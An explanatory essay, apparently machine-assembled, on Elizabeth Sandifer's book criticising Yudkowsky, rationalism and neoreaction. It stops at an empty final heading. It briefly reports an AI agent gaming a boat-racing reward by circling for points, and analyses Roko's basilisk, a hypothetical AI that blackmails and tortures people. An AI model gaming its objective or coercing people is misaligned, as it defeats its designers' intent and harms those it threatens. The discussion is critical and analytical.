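# Elizabeth Sandifer's critique of Yudkowsky, rationalism and neoreaction

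## Who is Elizabeth Sandifer, and what kind of book is "Neoreaction a Basilisk"?

Elizabeth Sandifer is an American cultural critic and the founder of Eruditorum Press, a website and small publisher. Her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* is a collection of essays on the far right. In its long title essay, she compares three internet writers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that artificial intelligence may destroy humanity, and two opponents of democracy, Mencius Moldbug and Nick Land. She first circulated that essay in 2016 and published the collection in 2017, both times under the name Philip Sandifer.

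Sandifer wrote about television and comics before she wrote about the far right. She is a former humanities academic, and her largest project before the book was *TARDIS Eruditorum*, a blog that went through the BBC series *Doctor Who* story by story to tell the history of Britain since 1963. A second long serial, *The Last War in Albion*, is about British comics. In 2015, right-wing fans led by the blogger Vox Day took over much of the ballot for the Hugo Awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction. Sandifer wrote a long essay against them and debated Day in a recording that she posted as *That's not the voice of god, that's just a ring modulator* (2015). That December, Eruditorum Press published a book of her essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Their Weapons*, named after the essay on the Hugos.

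In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer admits that computer science is well outside her field. Her subject is eccentricity, and she counts Yudkowsky, with some affection, among the crackpots she likes.

### The rationalists and neoreaction

The rationalists are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Yudkowsky became known through a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning, decision-making and AI. The community's common texts are the Sequences, a set of essays in which he teaches readers to notice their cognitive biases and to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Many members also expect machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence, and worry about the consequences.

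Neoreaction is a smaller movement, hostile to democracy and equality. Moldbug, the pen name of the software engineer Curtis Yarvin, started it on a blog in 2007. He wanted to turn states into companies, each run by a chief executive with nearly absolute power. He blamed the universities, the press and the civil service, which together he called the Cathedral, for moving opinion leftward. Land, a British philosopher who left the University of Warwick in the late 1990s and moved to China, took up these ideas in a 2012 essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", which gave the movement its second name. In a master's thesis in communication, *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, Zoda (2021) treats neoreactionaries as the intellectual vanguard of the alt-right, the looser online far right that became widely known during Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Sandifer acknowledges that Yudkowsky belongs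 to neither movement.

### How she made the book

Sandifer came to neoreaction through Land. The journalist Park MacDougald's essay *The Darkness Before the Right*, published in The Awl, presented Land as the neglected and more interesting pole of neoreaction. Sandifer found the essay after the comics writer Kieron Gillen linked to it on Twitter, and she names it in the acknowledgments to *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) as a major push to write.

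Sandifer wrote late at night and e-mailed the text in instalments to David Gerard, the main author of the article on Roko's basilisk at RationalWiki, a sceptics' site largely hostile to Yudkowsky. Gerard says in *Neoreaction a Basilisk by Phil Sandifer is kickstarting* that he begged to preview the book and then spent six months researching, editing, copyediting and helping with publicity. Sandifer credits him with pointing her to sources. Much of the research behind her account of the rationalists therefore came from someone who already had a settled view of them.

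The Kickstarter campaign opened on 1 May 2016 and raised about $3,000 in its first eighteen hours. By mid-May, backers could download the title essay as a PDF. Sandifer also sent review copies to rationalists and neoreactionaries who wanted to attack it. On the last day the campaign had raised more than $13,000, and she reported in Eruditorum Press' *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read* that she had never drawn so many backers. Some of the final 708 had paid for a "conspiracy zine" edition, which Power (2018) mentions in *Neoreaction* when introducing an interview with her.

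Most of the other essays began as rewards for reaching funding targets. The complete edition appeared in December 2017 (the bookseller Barnes & Noble dates the e-book to the 10th), with the title essay filling roughly half of it. Six more follow:

- "The Blind All-Seeing Eye of Gamergate", on the online harassment campaign that grew out of video-game culture in 2014.
- "Theses on a President", which treats Trump as a pathological condition of New York City. Sandifer wrote most of it before the 2016 election.
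- "No Law for the Lions and Many Laws for the Oxen is Liberty", written with her Eruditorum Press colleague Jack Graham, on the Austrian School of free-market economics and its place in the ancestry of the alt-right.
- "Lizard People, Dear Reader", on the conspiracy theorist David Icke.
- "My Vagina is Haunted", on feminists who reject transgender women.
- "Zero to Zero", on Peter Thiel, the investor who put money behind both Yudkowsky and Moldbug.

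In her introduction, Sandifer warns that the seven pieces do not build a single argument. She also declines to spend time on what to do about the alt-right, because she thinks the answer is obviously to smash its bases of power, with violence if necessary. She writes for people who already agree that these movements are bad and makes little effort to win over anyone else.

### Philosophy as a horror story

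The title essay has no proper chapters. In the last excerpt she posted during the campaign, *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (Eruditorum Press), Sandifer counts seven "quasi-chapters", with epigraphs as the nearest thing to breaks between them. The first epigraph comes from *The Monster at the End of This Book*, a picture book in which Grover of *Sesame Street* begs the child not to turn the page, then discovers that he is the monster. In her original blurb for *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2016), Sandifer describes the essay as "a horror novel written in the form of a lengthy Internet comment" and promises that it too has a monster at the end, but one that will not turn out to be "ourselves all along".

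Sandifer sketches the method of horror philosophy in Eruditorum Press' *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*. It balances between a first "yes", which the thinker is running away from, and a later "yes" that interrupts a series of refusals. Roughly, someone accepts a premise, sees where it leads, rejects one consequence after another, and finally meets one they can't dismiss.

Refutation is a secondary aim of the book. Sandifer wrote in May 2016 that full refutations of Yudkowsky's rationalism and of neoreaction already existed, and that her own summaries of the case against the three men served "a grander and more oblique design". It would therefore be unfair to fault her for not answering Yudkowsky point by point, but the many factual and philosophical claims she makes still need to be true.

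Sandifer took the word "basilisk", the name of a legendary serpent that kills with its gaze, from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010 about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The title's odd grammar comes from William Blake's *Europe a Prophecy*, which, as she notes on the Eruditorum Press podcast page, has a giant snake on its title page. In the essay she extends the word to a way of reading. For each of her three writers, she looks for an idea that his own thinking produces and that he cannot bear to face. Yudkowsky's is the AI of the thought experiment. Moldbug's, in Eruditorum Press' first excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, is Karl Marx, whose questions he keeps asking without ever confronting Marx's answers. Land went looking for the violent destruction of the self, and on her account he found it and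 declined to take it. nickjagged, in a StoryGraph review of *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, describes these basilisks as ideas that live in the cracks of a system, beyond the utopia at its end, and make that utopia dead from the outset.

This kind of criticism is appealing because the target cannot object that the critic relies on outside premises. But it is easy to abuse, because a critic can nearly always find something an author leaves out and call it repressed. Sandifer's reading of Moldbug is doubtful for this reason. She concedes that his silence about Marx could be plain contempt, and that the reader who sees Marx behind every paragraph already knows some Marxism. Her reading of Yudkowsky is stronger, at least at the start, because the thought experiment came from his own forum.

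### From doom to Blake

The essay begins "Let us assume that we are fucked". Sandifer guesses, without arguing for it, that a second Great Depression will merge with climate change and kill people on a huge scale, though she leaves room for a rogue AI. She calls people who try to hold off the disaster "decelerationist", whether they are cutting carbon emissions or working towards a safe AI, and she thinks their project is good but probably hopeless. Her assumption leads to a question, which she puts most plainly in the 2017 introduction: "if winning is off the table, what should we do instead?" Someone who thinks the disasters are avoidable has much less reason to ask it.

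Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land suit the question because each has his own story about how things end. Sandifer also draws on Thomas Ligotti, an American horror writer, for the idea that consciousness is itself a catastrophe inflicted on us by a blind universe. Alex Sarll, in a Goodreads review of *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2016), reports that she ties this idea to a reading of Milton in which all speech is sin. She also brings in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines and the television series *Hannibal*.

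Sandifer draws on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer from Martinique, when she discusses race. She argues that white nationalists are terrified of invasion and that this terror is their weak point, so she tries to imagine wanting to be invaded, and even speaks of a "right to be invaded". Her model is what she calls Fanon's dual consciousness, in which a black person under colonial rule has one self within the black community and another that he performs for white observers. Fanon saw this as misery, but Sandifer says that better circumstances could produce a version worth having. To her own surprise, her best example so far is Yudkowsky, who makes decisions as though an imaginary predictor were watching him.

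One step in Sandifer's argument, that European culture is unique in never having been taken over by another culture, is false as she states it. Commenters under the excerpt gave the Mongols, the Moors in Spain, the Ottomans and the Norman Conquest as counterexamples, and Sarll pointed out that Bhutan might claim the same record. One commenter tried to save the claim by treating Europe as a single bloc since the early Middle Ages, but then doubted that many Europeans see themselves that way. The argument can probably do without the claim, since white nationalists may dread invasion whatever Europe's history has been. But she had used it to explain why the idea of a right to be invaded is powerful, and that explanation no longer holds.

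Sandifer then spends about thirty pages on Blake, some of them on *The Book of Urizen*. Its title character, who represents reason and law, ends up confined in a world of his own measuring, which is probably why she included him in a book about people who call themselves rationalists.

The essay's conclusion is harder to state, and Sandifer intends this. Her introduction describes the ending as "considerably more oblique" than the beginning and mentions limits to what she is willing or able to explain. Kit Power, an admirer, admitted that the ending "plain got away from me". Readers who do summarize it reach similar conclusions. In a review also titled *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, owlectomy (2016), one of the book's backers, takes the point to be that rationality needs empathy and imagination to get beyond a small, closed picture of the world, and that this means living with uncertainty. The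 blogger behind *Too Much Berard*, writing on Goodreads, found the argument hard to follow but gave a fuller summary: all three men fear infection by the Other, they want a strange future only if they can control it, they will not get that, and empathy has proved the more resilient outlook, though perhaps not resilient enough. If that is right, Sandifer ends with advice on how to live through a defeat, which answers her opening question but gives no reason to revise the odds of any particular catastrophe.

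Sandifer is blunter near the end of the collection, where she calls every detail of the alt-right stupid. When Robinson (2022) read her the passage in *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, an interview for *Current Affairs*, she replied that she stood by every word. The verdict is odd in a book with two hundred pages of close reading, and some of her readers noticed the tension.

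### Reception outside the rationalist community

Most people who rated the book on Goodreads liked it: about 70% of its 460 ratings are four or five stars, though several of the reviewers had backed the crowdfunding campaign or already followed Sandifer's blog. Even friendly reviews make the same complaints, that she wanders, needed an editor, and leaves too little room for explanation amid the mockery. Pavol Hardos called the book indispensable but thought the title essay was its weakest part, and said that the link between the three thinkers "never quite coheres, but it does rhyme". A reader named Naomi first gave it two stars, then came back six years later to say that she had never stopped thinking about its arguments, especially the idea that AI doom is a philosophical trap that is easy to argue oneself into and hard to get out of.

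The music critic Tom Ewing, whose blog *Popular* works through Britain's number-one singles, reviewed the book favourably during the campaign. In Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, Sandifer called his review insightful, funny and complimentary. Ewing also caught a small error that no other reader had spotted, which was so hard to work around that she promised backers a short essay about it. Power, reviewing the book for the website *Ginger Nuts of Horror*, loved it as horror. Power had read none of the three writers and acknowledged being unable to judge whether Sandifer had described them correctly. Such praise is good evidence that she can make difficult material readable, but it doesn't show whether she is accurate.

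Interest picked up again in 2022, when *Vanity Fair* reported on Yarvin's influence among Republican candidates, including J.D. Vance. Robinson's interview followed in May. In October NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge invited Sandifer to talk about the book, which it called a "cult classic" in its announcement.

Scholars have mainly used the book as a guide to neoreaction. Before the full edition came out, an essay in VoegelinView called it perhaps the only book on the subject. Zoda cites it for Yarvin's views on slavery, to explain why programmers protest when he appears at their conferences. Zoda also titles a closing section "The Right to be Invaded", a phrase from Sandifer's pages on race. Academics writing about Moldbug have also repeated her remark that he never takes Marxism seriously as an opponent.

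## What does she argue about Yudkowsky, the Singularity and Roko's basilisk?

Sandifer complains that Yudkowsky has no standing in AI research, presents science fiction as scholarship, hopes for a benevolent machine that will bring him back to life, and leads something close to a cult. All four complaints stem from his interest in the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. In her most original argument, she reads his work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, as a way of living in the presence of an imaginary God.

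### His qualifications and his institute

In her 2022 interview with Robinson, Sandifer said that Yudkowsky had no computer science qualifications, had never built an AI, did not understand how AI works and, to the best of her knowledge, could not code. He has no degree, and he is not known for building any AI system. The charge of technical ignorance is less fair. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky spends more than a hundred pages extending causal diagrams, a mathematical tool that AI researchers helped to develop. The work is closer to philosophy than to engineering, but it required some technical understanding.

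In her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that a major charity watchdog had evaluated Yudkowsky's institute and declared that donating to it "would likely cause active harm to their stated mission". The institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. The watchdog is evidently GiveWell, whose co-director Holden Karnofsky posted a long assessment on LessWrong in May 2012.

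Karnofsky (2012) did write that withholding money was probably better for the institute's mission than giving it. He thought losing donations might push the institute to improve, and feared that its plan to build a powerful AI agent with "Friendly" goals was more dangerous than building AI as a tool that only answers questions. But Sandifer's summary omits most of his qualifications. GiveWell endorsed only the decision not to recommend the institute, and Karnofsky presented the arguments as his own and open to revision. He also called reducing extinction risks a fairly promising cause, so he was much more sceptical of the institute than of its subject.

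Karnofsky then changed his mind about much of this. He went on to run Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, to August 2016, three months after Sandifer's post. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announces another $3.75 million and lists later grants of about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. These grants total roughly $14.6 million in general support. Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) explains that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying, but had since concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

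But the grants don't show that MIRI's research was good. Before making the first one, Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review five of MIRI's recent results. On the whole, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy made the larger 2017 grant after a very positive review by a respected machine learning researcher, but it remained sceptical overall.

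Sandifer's verdict of "no significant accomplishments" is harsh but has some expert support, at least as applied to the papers from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (he wrote none of the five). It overlooks MIRI's part in setting the agenda. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it. This is the problem of giving a powerful AI goals that match what people want.

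### Science fiction and cults

Sandifer told Robinson that Yudkowsky "writes science fiction novels that he passes off as philosophy and scholarship". He fears that an AI will take over and destroy humanity because it has other uses for our atoms, and she said this fear has nothing to do with anything happening in AI research.

That was already too strong in 2022. In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same targets. AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their makers did not want are therefore a practical research problem. Also in 2016, Open Philanthropy and its advisers thought that safety research was most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge AI research. Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction is a far bigger claim, and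 the boat-racing example doesn't establish it.

The word "cult" is harder to test. Karnofsky gives Sandifer some support, since he complained that the institute's supporters often attributed disagreement to other people's inferior rationality, without good evidence that their own was superior. But he published that complaint on Yudkowsky's own forum, and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the criticisms were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered. Such openness to criticism is unusual in a cult. In Sandifer's favour, Yudkowsky was able to ban discussion of Roko's basilisk from the forum for about five years.

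### Newcomb's problem

Sandifer approaches the basilisk through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor of human choices offers someone two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the person to take both.

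Sandifer says that the obvious solution is to declare perfect predictors of human behaviour "inherently silly ideas". She thinks Yudkowsky can't do this because he wants a future AI to reincarnate him as a perfect simulation. But the puzzle doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the person makes. Then the average payoffs are:

- one box: 1,000,000*p*
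- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

Taking one box and taking both have the same average payoff when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, which gives *p* = 0.5005. If the predictor is more accurate than that, taking one box is better. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, one box is worth $600,000 on average and both boxes are worth $401,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses 99%, which gives averages of $990,000 and $11,000. Someone who knows a friend well might manage 60%, so Sandifer's objection rules out only an extreme version of the problem.

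This arithmetic doesn't refute the case for taking both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the person does now can change that. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is then worth 1,000,000*q* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000*q* dollars, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*. In his paper, Yudkowsky illustrates the point by supposing that the opaque box has no back and a friend is looking inside. Whatever the friend sees, taking both boxes would bring in an extra $1,000.

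The two calculations differ on whether the chance of a full box should vary with the choice. Defenders of taking both boxes admit that people who take one usually get richer, but they say the predictor is paying people to be irrational. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reply that the predictor pays for a choice, however someone arrives at it, and anybody is free to make that choice.

Some scholars doubt Newcomb's problem itself, for better reasons than Sandifer's. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two answers presuppose different relations between the choice and the prediction. Slezak (2005) reports in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey eventually stopped regarding the puzzle as a genuine decision problem and compared such puzzles to Escher's impossible staircase.

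### Timeless decision theory

Philosophers have two standard approaches. Evidential decision theorists choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken, so they take one box. Causal decision theorists choose the action with the best expected effects, so they take both boxes.

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from how the predictor works. If it ran an accurate simulation of Andy last night, Andy carries out the same computation when he chooses this morning. He cannot take one box if the simulation took two, just as two working calculators cannot give different answers to the same sum. Either the computation outputs "one box" both times and he gets $1,000,000, or it outputs "two boxes" both times and he gets $1,000. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's rule is to choose as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. The reasoning also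 covers a predictor whose simulation is only probably accurate, though he admits that his way of representing this is "somewhat ad-hoc".

Sandifer describes this basic idea correctly, but she says that the theory's "only real virtue" over its rivals is that it has a single correct answer to Newcomb's problem. That can't be right, because both standard theories also give a single answer, and evidential theorists give the same one as Yudkowsky. He wanted a theory that gave a particular combination of answers.

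Another of his test cases involves chewing gum. A gene gives people both a taste for gum and a tendency to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is better in both groups, yet chewers as a whole die far more often because most of them carry the gene. A simple evidential decision theorist avoids gum because wanting it suggests having the gene, while a timeless decision theorist chews it because the gene doesn't simulate anyone's decision.

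Yudkowsky's paper also covers the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player facing an exact copy of themselves does better by cooperating, because the copy will make the same choice.

| | Newcomb's problem | Gum | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory (simple version) | One box | Avoid | Cooperate |
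| Causal theory | Both boxes | Chew | Betray |
| Timeless theory | One box | Chew | Cooperate |

People still dispute whether the bottom row gives the right answers. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can settle the dispute, because the theories differ only about what would have happened if someone had chosen otherwise. Sandifer could fairly have called his theory unfinished, since his 2010 paper leaves the full formal procedure for later, and he and Soares have since replaced the theory with a successor.

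### Living with the predictor

Sandifer's use of timeless decision theory is much more original than her objections to it. Someone who follows the theory and faces a predictor treats their choice and the prediction of it as two runs of the same computation. Sandifer infers that they see themselves both as the person deciding and as an outsider evaluating how they decide. This is an interpretation, and it seems reasonable, because anyone who asks what an accurate model of them would do has to look at themselves from outside.

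Sandifer then extends this to the whole of life. She says that embracing the theory means living in a "self-imposed panopticon", a prison where the inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Believers wonder what the predictor thinks of their shoes, jobs and sexual tastes. Her claim about the theory is mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their version agrees with the standard theories whenever an action's own effects are the only things that vary with it. Nobody fills boxes based on a prediction of which shoes someone will buy, so a timeless decision theorist would choose shoes the same way as anyone else.

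She connects this inner division with Fanon's dual consciousness and with the American writer W.E.B. Du Bois's description of seeing oneself through the eyes of a world that looks on in "amused contempt and pity". The similarity is real but limited. Fanon's black subject has to perform for people who hold power over him and judge him by their standards. Newcomb's predictor forecasts a choice and fills a box without judging the person choosing by any standards, and she considers only her own goals.

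Sandifer next turns to religion, which she suggests creates dual consciousness much as race does. A person who lives under Milton's God also sees himself through another's eyes. The analogy fits God better than the predictor, because God judges people.

The last step of Sandifer's argument is that "the whole reason" for Yudkowsky's project is constant communion with an AI god on which he hopes to run forever. He does hope to escape death, and favours cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. But his institute gives a different reason for studying decisions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents the subject as necessary for making very capable AI systems serve human interests. Yudkowsky could have motives he doesn't state, but Sandifer infers this one from his wish for immortality, which isn't enough to show why he built the theory.

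Sandifer's argument is more convincing as a description of a certain kind of believer. Someone who expects a future AI to reconstruct and judge them does have an observer to think about, and might well worry about every decision. Roko's post was about people in that position.

### What happened on LessWrong

Roko, a LessWrong user, published his argument in July 2010. He combined timeless decision theory with another of Yudkowsky's proposals, that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want after further moral progress. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to preventing it.

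LessWrong's history of the episode uses two agents to explain how a threat could work backwards in time. Alice lives now, and Bob will exist later. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly, she can see that he will punish her unless she leaves him money, so his threat affects her before he exists. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they were better able to simulate the AI.

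Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capitals, that nobody should think about such blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He deleted the post and the discussion and banned the topic, partly because Roko had mentioned a person at the institute who had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea. The ban made the basilisk famous. For several years the main source on it was RationalWiki, and in 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. By late 2015 LessWrong allowed discussion again.

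Sandifer has given two incompatible accounts of how people reacted to the basilisk. In 2016 she wrote that it "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it. In 2022 she told Robinson that the "AI cultists, broadly speaking", had an epic panic attack and that everyone was having an emotional meltdown. The evidence supports the first account. Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, and LessWrong user Gwern reported that "only a few" members seemed to take the idea very seriously. People speak more loosely in interviews than they write in essays, but Sandifer already knew in 2016 that the panic wasn't widespread.

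She also said in 2022 that Roko had basically reinvented Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the punishment for disbelief would be so terrible. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, had already answered this comparison in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Roko argued that nobody should build an AI of this kind because it would torture people, not that anyone should give in to its threat. David Gerard, later Sandifer's editor, remarked in the original thread that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Bensinger adds that other users promptly rejected the argument, and that he found no example of anyone using it to raise money. He has an obvious interest in defending his employer, and he seems to have written LessWrong's history too, so the two accounts are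 not independent. But both quote the original exchanges at length, and the quotations support his description of Roko's conclusion.

The comparison with Pascal captures the basic structure of the threat, in which a vast punishment outweighs its small chance. It leaves out the supposed link between a person's prediction of the AI and the AI's later behaviour, which was new in Roko's argument and is also where the argument fails.

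The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices uses resources and can't change those choices. That is enough for a causal decision theorist but not for Yudkowsky, because agents who follow his theory sometimes honour commitments that no longer benefit them. He also replies that the link requires the victim to know the AI's reasoning in great detail, as Alice knows Bob's, and that nobody on Earth does. Without that knowledge, the AI does best if people believe it will punish them and it never does.

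Even if the link were real, a person would also have a reason to ignore the threat. Suppose that the AI loses *c* by punishing her and gains *b* if she helps, that the threat raises the probability of her helping by *d*, and that she still refuses with probability *r*. The AI punishes her only if she refuses, so a policy of punishment benefits it only if *d* × *b* is greater than *r* × *c*. For someone who never gives in to blackmail, *d* is zero, and the AI gains nothing by threatening her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their newer theory resist extortion in this way, but according to LessWrong's history, nobody has yet formally proved which of these theories are safe from blackmail.

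That gap helps to explain the ban. Yudkowsky later said that he never thought Roko's scenario was right, but feared that some repaired version might be, and saw no benefit in exposing readers to it. His first comment fits this fairly well, since even while shouting he said that the obvious policy was to ignore such blackmail. But he also called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought", which shows more alarm than his later explanations suggest. Sandifer is therefore right that Yudkowsky's own theories produced something he badly wanted people not to think about. But he had an answer to it, and he gave the core of that answer in the comment that announced the ban.

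## How does she connect rationalism with neoreaction, and does the connection hold?

Sandifer does not think Yudkowsky belongs to the far right, so she has to explain why he is in her book about it. She first interprets Moldbug and Land, then lists people, money and conversations that link them to the rationalists.

### Moldbug as a failed Marxist

In her 2022 interview with Robinson, Sandifer said that Moldbug is obsessed with order and thinks rebelliousness is inherently bad. He wants a state to be run by a chief executive whom only a board of directors could dismiss, and he once proposed Steve Jobs as the ruler of an independent California. Sandifer treats the Jobs proposal as a stunt to get attention, but thinks he means the principle behind it. Her dislike is partly a matter of taste, because Moldbug despises English radicals such as the Levellers and rebellious artists such as Blake,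 many of whom she regards as role models.

Sandifer is right about what Moldbug wants, but his reasons are more interesting than a love of order. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, quotes him at length in *Moldbug Sold Out*. Moldbug argues that dictators terrorise people because rivals might overthrow them, and that democratic parties hand out public money because they need votes. He thinks a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no reason to do either, and that shareholders would want the state to stay small and lawful. To make the ruler secure, he suggested weapons that fire only with a government code, so that a mutiny would fail. But it is hard to decide who should hold the codes. If the chief executive has them, the board can't dismiss him, and if the board has them, its members have a reason to fight over them.

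Sandifer accepts that a few powerful institutions decide which opinions are respectable, but she objects that the Cathedral leaves out finance. Her example is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which was under way when she spoke. Musk needed only money to take over a huge media platform, not help from professors, officials or newspapers.

Moldbug does discuss money elsewhere. In the passages Alexander quotes, a party that captures a state diverts the state's revenue to supporters. But this is money coming from the state, and Sandifer's point is that rich people can also buy influence over the state. Land's summary of the Cathedral does begin with capitalists paying for political favours. Sandifer quotes this summary in the 2016 excerpt that introduces the two men, and says that Land is "prettifying" Moldbug.

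In the same excerpt she calls Moldbug a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, too light for nuclear fusion to begin. (She told Robinson that the image came from Jack Graham.) She means that he starts from many of Marx's observations, then makes some wild generalisation and loses track of the argument. As evidence, she searched his blog and found only 113 mentions of Marx in more than a million words, compared with 469 of Hitler. She also discusses a late essay in which Moldbug declares that "America is a communist country" and insists that this is true however one interprets it. He never names Marx in the essay or considers whether Marx's principles govern America.

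The count proves little, because a search for "Marx" misses anything Moldbug wrote about communism without using the name. The essay is better evidence, since a writer who defends every meaning of a sentence ought to discuss the most obvious one, but it shows only that he was careless about communism. The two men disagree about causes, since Marx explained a society's ruling ideas by who owns its wealth, while Moldbug explains them by the power of professors, journalists and officials. Many people who are far from Marxism also distrust an elite consensus. "Failed Marxist" describes well what Moldbug's theory lacks, but it doesn't show where his thinking was heading.

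### Land and the exit

Unlike Moldbug, Land knew the Marxist tradition well. In the 1990s he belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, a loose group of academics who mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk. Sandifer describes "The Dark Enlightenment" as mostly a summary of Moldbug with commentary. She notices that Land uses the first person only once in it and never says outright that Moldbug is right. She thinks joining a far-right subculture as performance art is exactly the sort of thing Land would do, and she leaves open whether he is serious.

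Exit is the most important idea in her reading. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land contrasts "voice", trying to change a government by taking part in politics, with "exit", leaving it. He identifies voice with democracy, and writes that for hardcore neoreactionaries democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". Sandifer thinks Land is interested in Moldbug because Moldbug reduces liberty to the right to say no. She writes that this leaves people with whatever part of a threat comes after "or you can". She points out that Land used this right himself when he left Britain and found that he preferred Shanghai.

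Exit does little for people who can't afford to move or whom no other state will admit. Moldbug's proposal to divide the world into many small dictatorships relies on it heavily, because the rulers are supposed to compete for residents. About ten years after he first encountered the movement, Alexander complained in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* that Moldbug never explained what would happen if the dictators were evil.

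Sandifer calls Moldbug a utopian and Land a pessimist, and the contrast fits them well. Moldbug had a plan for almost everything, including an "Antiversity", a rival to the universities that would tell the truth so reliably that the public would eventually hand its allies the government. Land doubted Moldbug's plans for life after democracy. He coined the name Gnon by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God". It stands for reality, whether or not a God is behind it, so atheists and Christians in the movement could use it to talk about the same thing. Sandifer thinks Gnon also had a private meaning for Land. In her reading, after a breakdown that he described in his own writing, he found Gnon where someone else might have found God, and it offered him no comfort.

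She is less convincing when she says that Land went looking for destruction and then declined it. A reader commented under the excerpt that Land still seemed to want technology and capital to consume humanity, and had merely found new allies. Alexander likewise recalls that Land was always open about his excitement at robots killing all humans. Land also comes closest to Yudkowsky here, since both think machine intelligence could end the human race, though Yudkowsky has spent his career trying to prevent it.

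### People, money and fiction

In her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer listed the links between rationalists and neoreactionaries. Her best example is Michael Anissimov, who wrote the neoreactionary guide *A Critique of Democracy* and named his blog More Right in imitation of LessWrong. According to RationalWiki's article *Neoreactionary movement*, he had worked for Yudkowsky's institute. RationalWiki is hardly independent of Sandifer, given Gerard's role there, but Anissimov also posted on LessWrong himself, telling other users in 2014 that neoreaction involved more than monarchy.

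Moldbug's own connection to rationalism is older and weaker. He commented on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed. Sandifer claimed no more than that in 2016, but in 2022 she told Robinson that Moldbug had won his first readers on Overcoming Bias before starting his own blog. Yudkowsky agrees that Moldbug commented there but says he already had an audience when he arrived. Moldbug later wrote against Yudkowsky with what Sandifer calls "the ardor only an ex-believer can muster", though she is guessing that he was ever a believer.

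Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute, and his venture capital firm invested in Moldbug's software company. Sandifer wrote in 2022 that Thiel "bankrolled" them both, which obscures the difference between a donation and an investment. A shared funder is also poor evidence of shared politics. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats, later funded Yudkowsky's institute too.

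Sandifer's last example is Land's novella *Phyl-Undhu*, which includes a riff on Roko's basilisk and a character called Alex Scott, who voices one of Alexander's ideas about the Great Filter. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops life from spreading across the galaxy. Land had clearly been reading the rationalists, but we can't tell from the novella whether they were learning anything from him.

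### How many neoreactionaries were on LessWrong?

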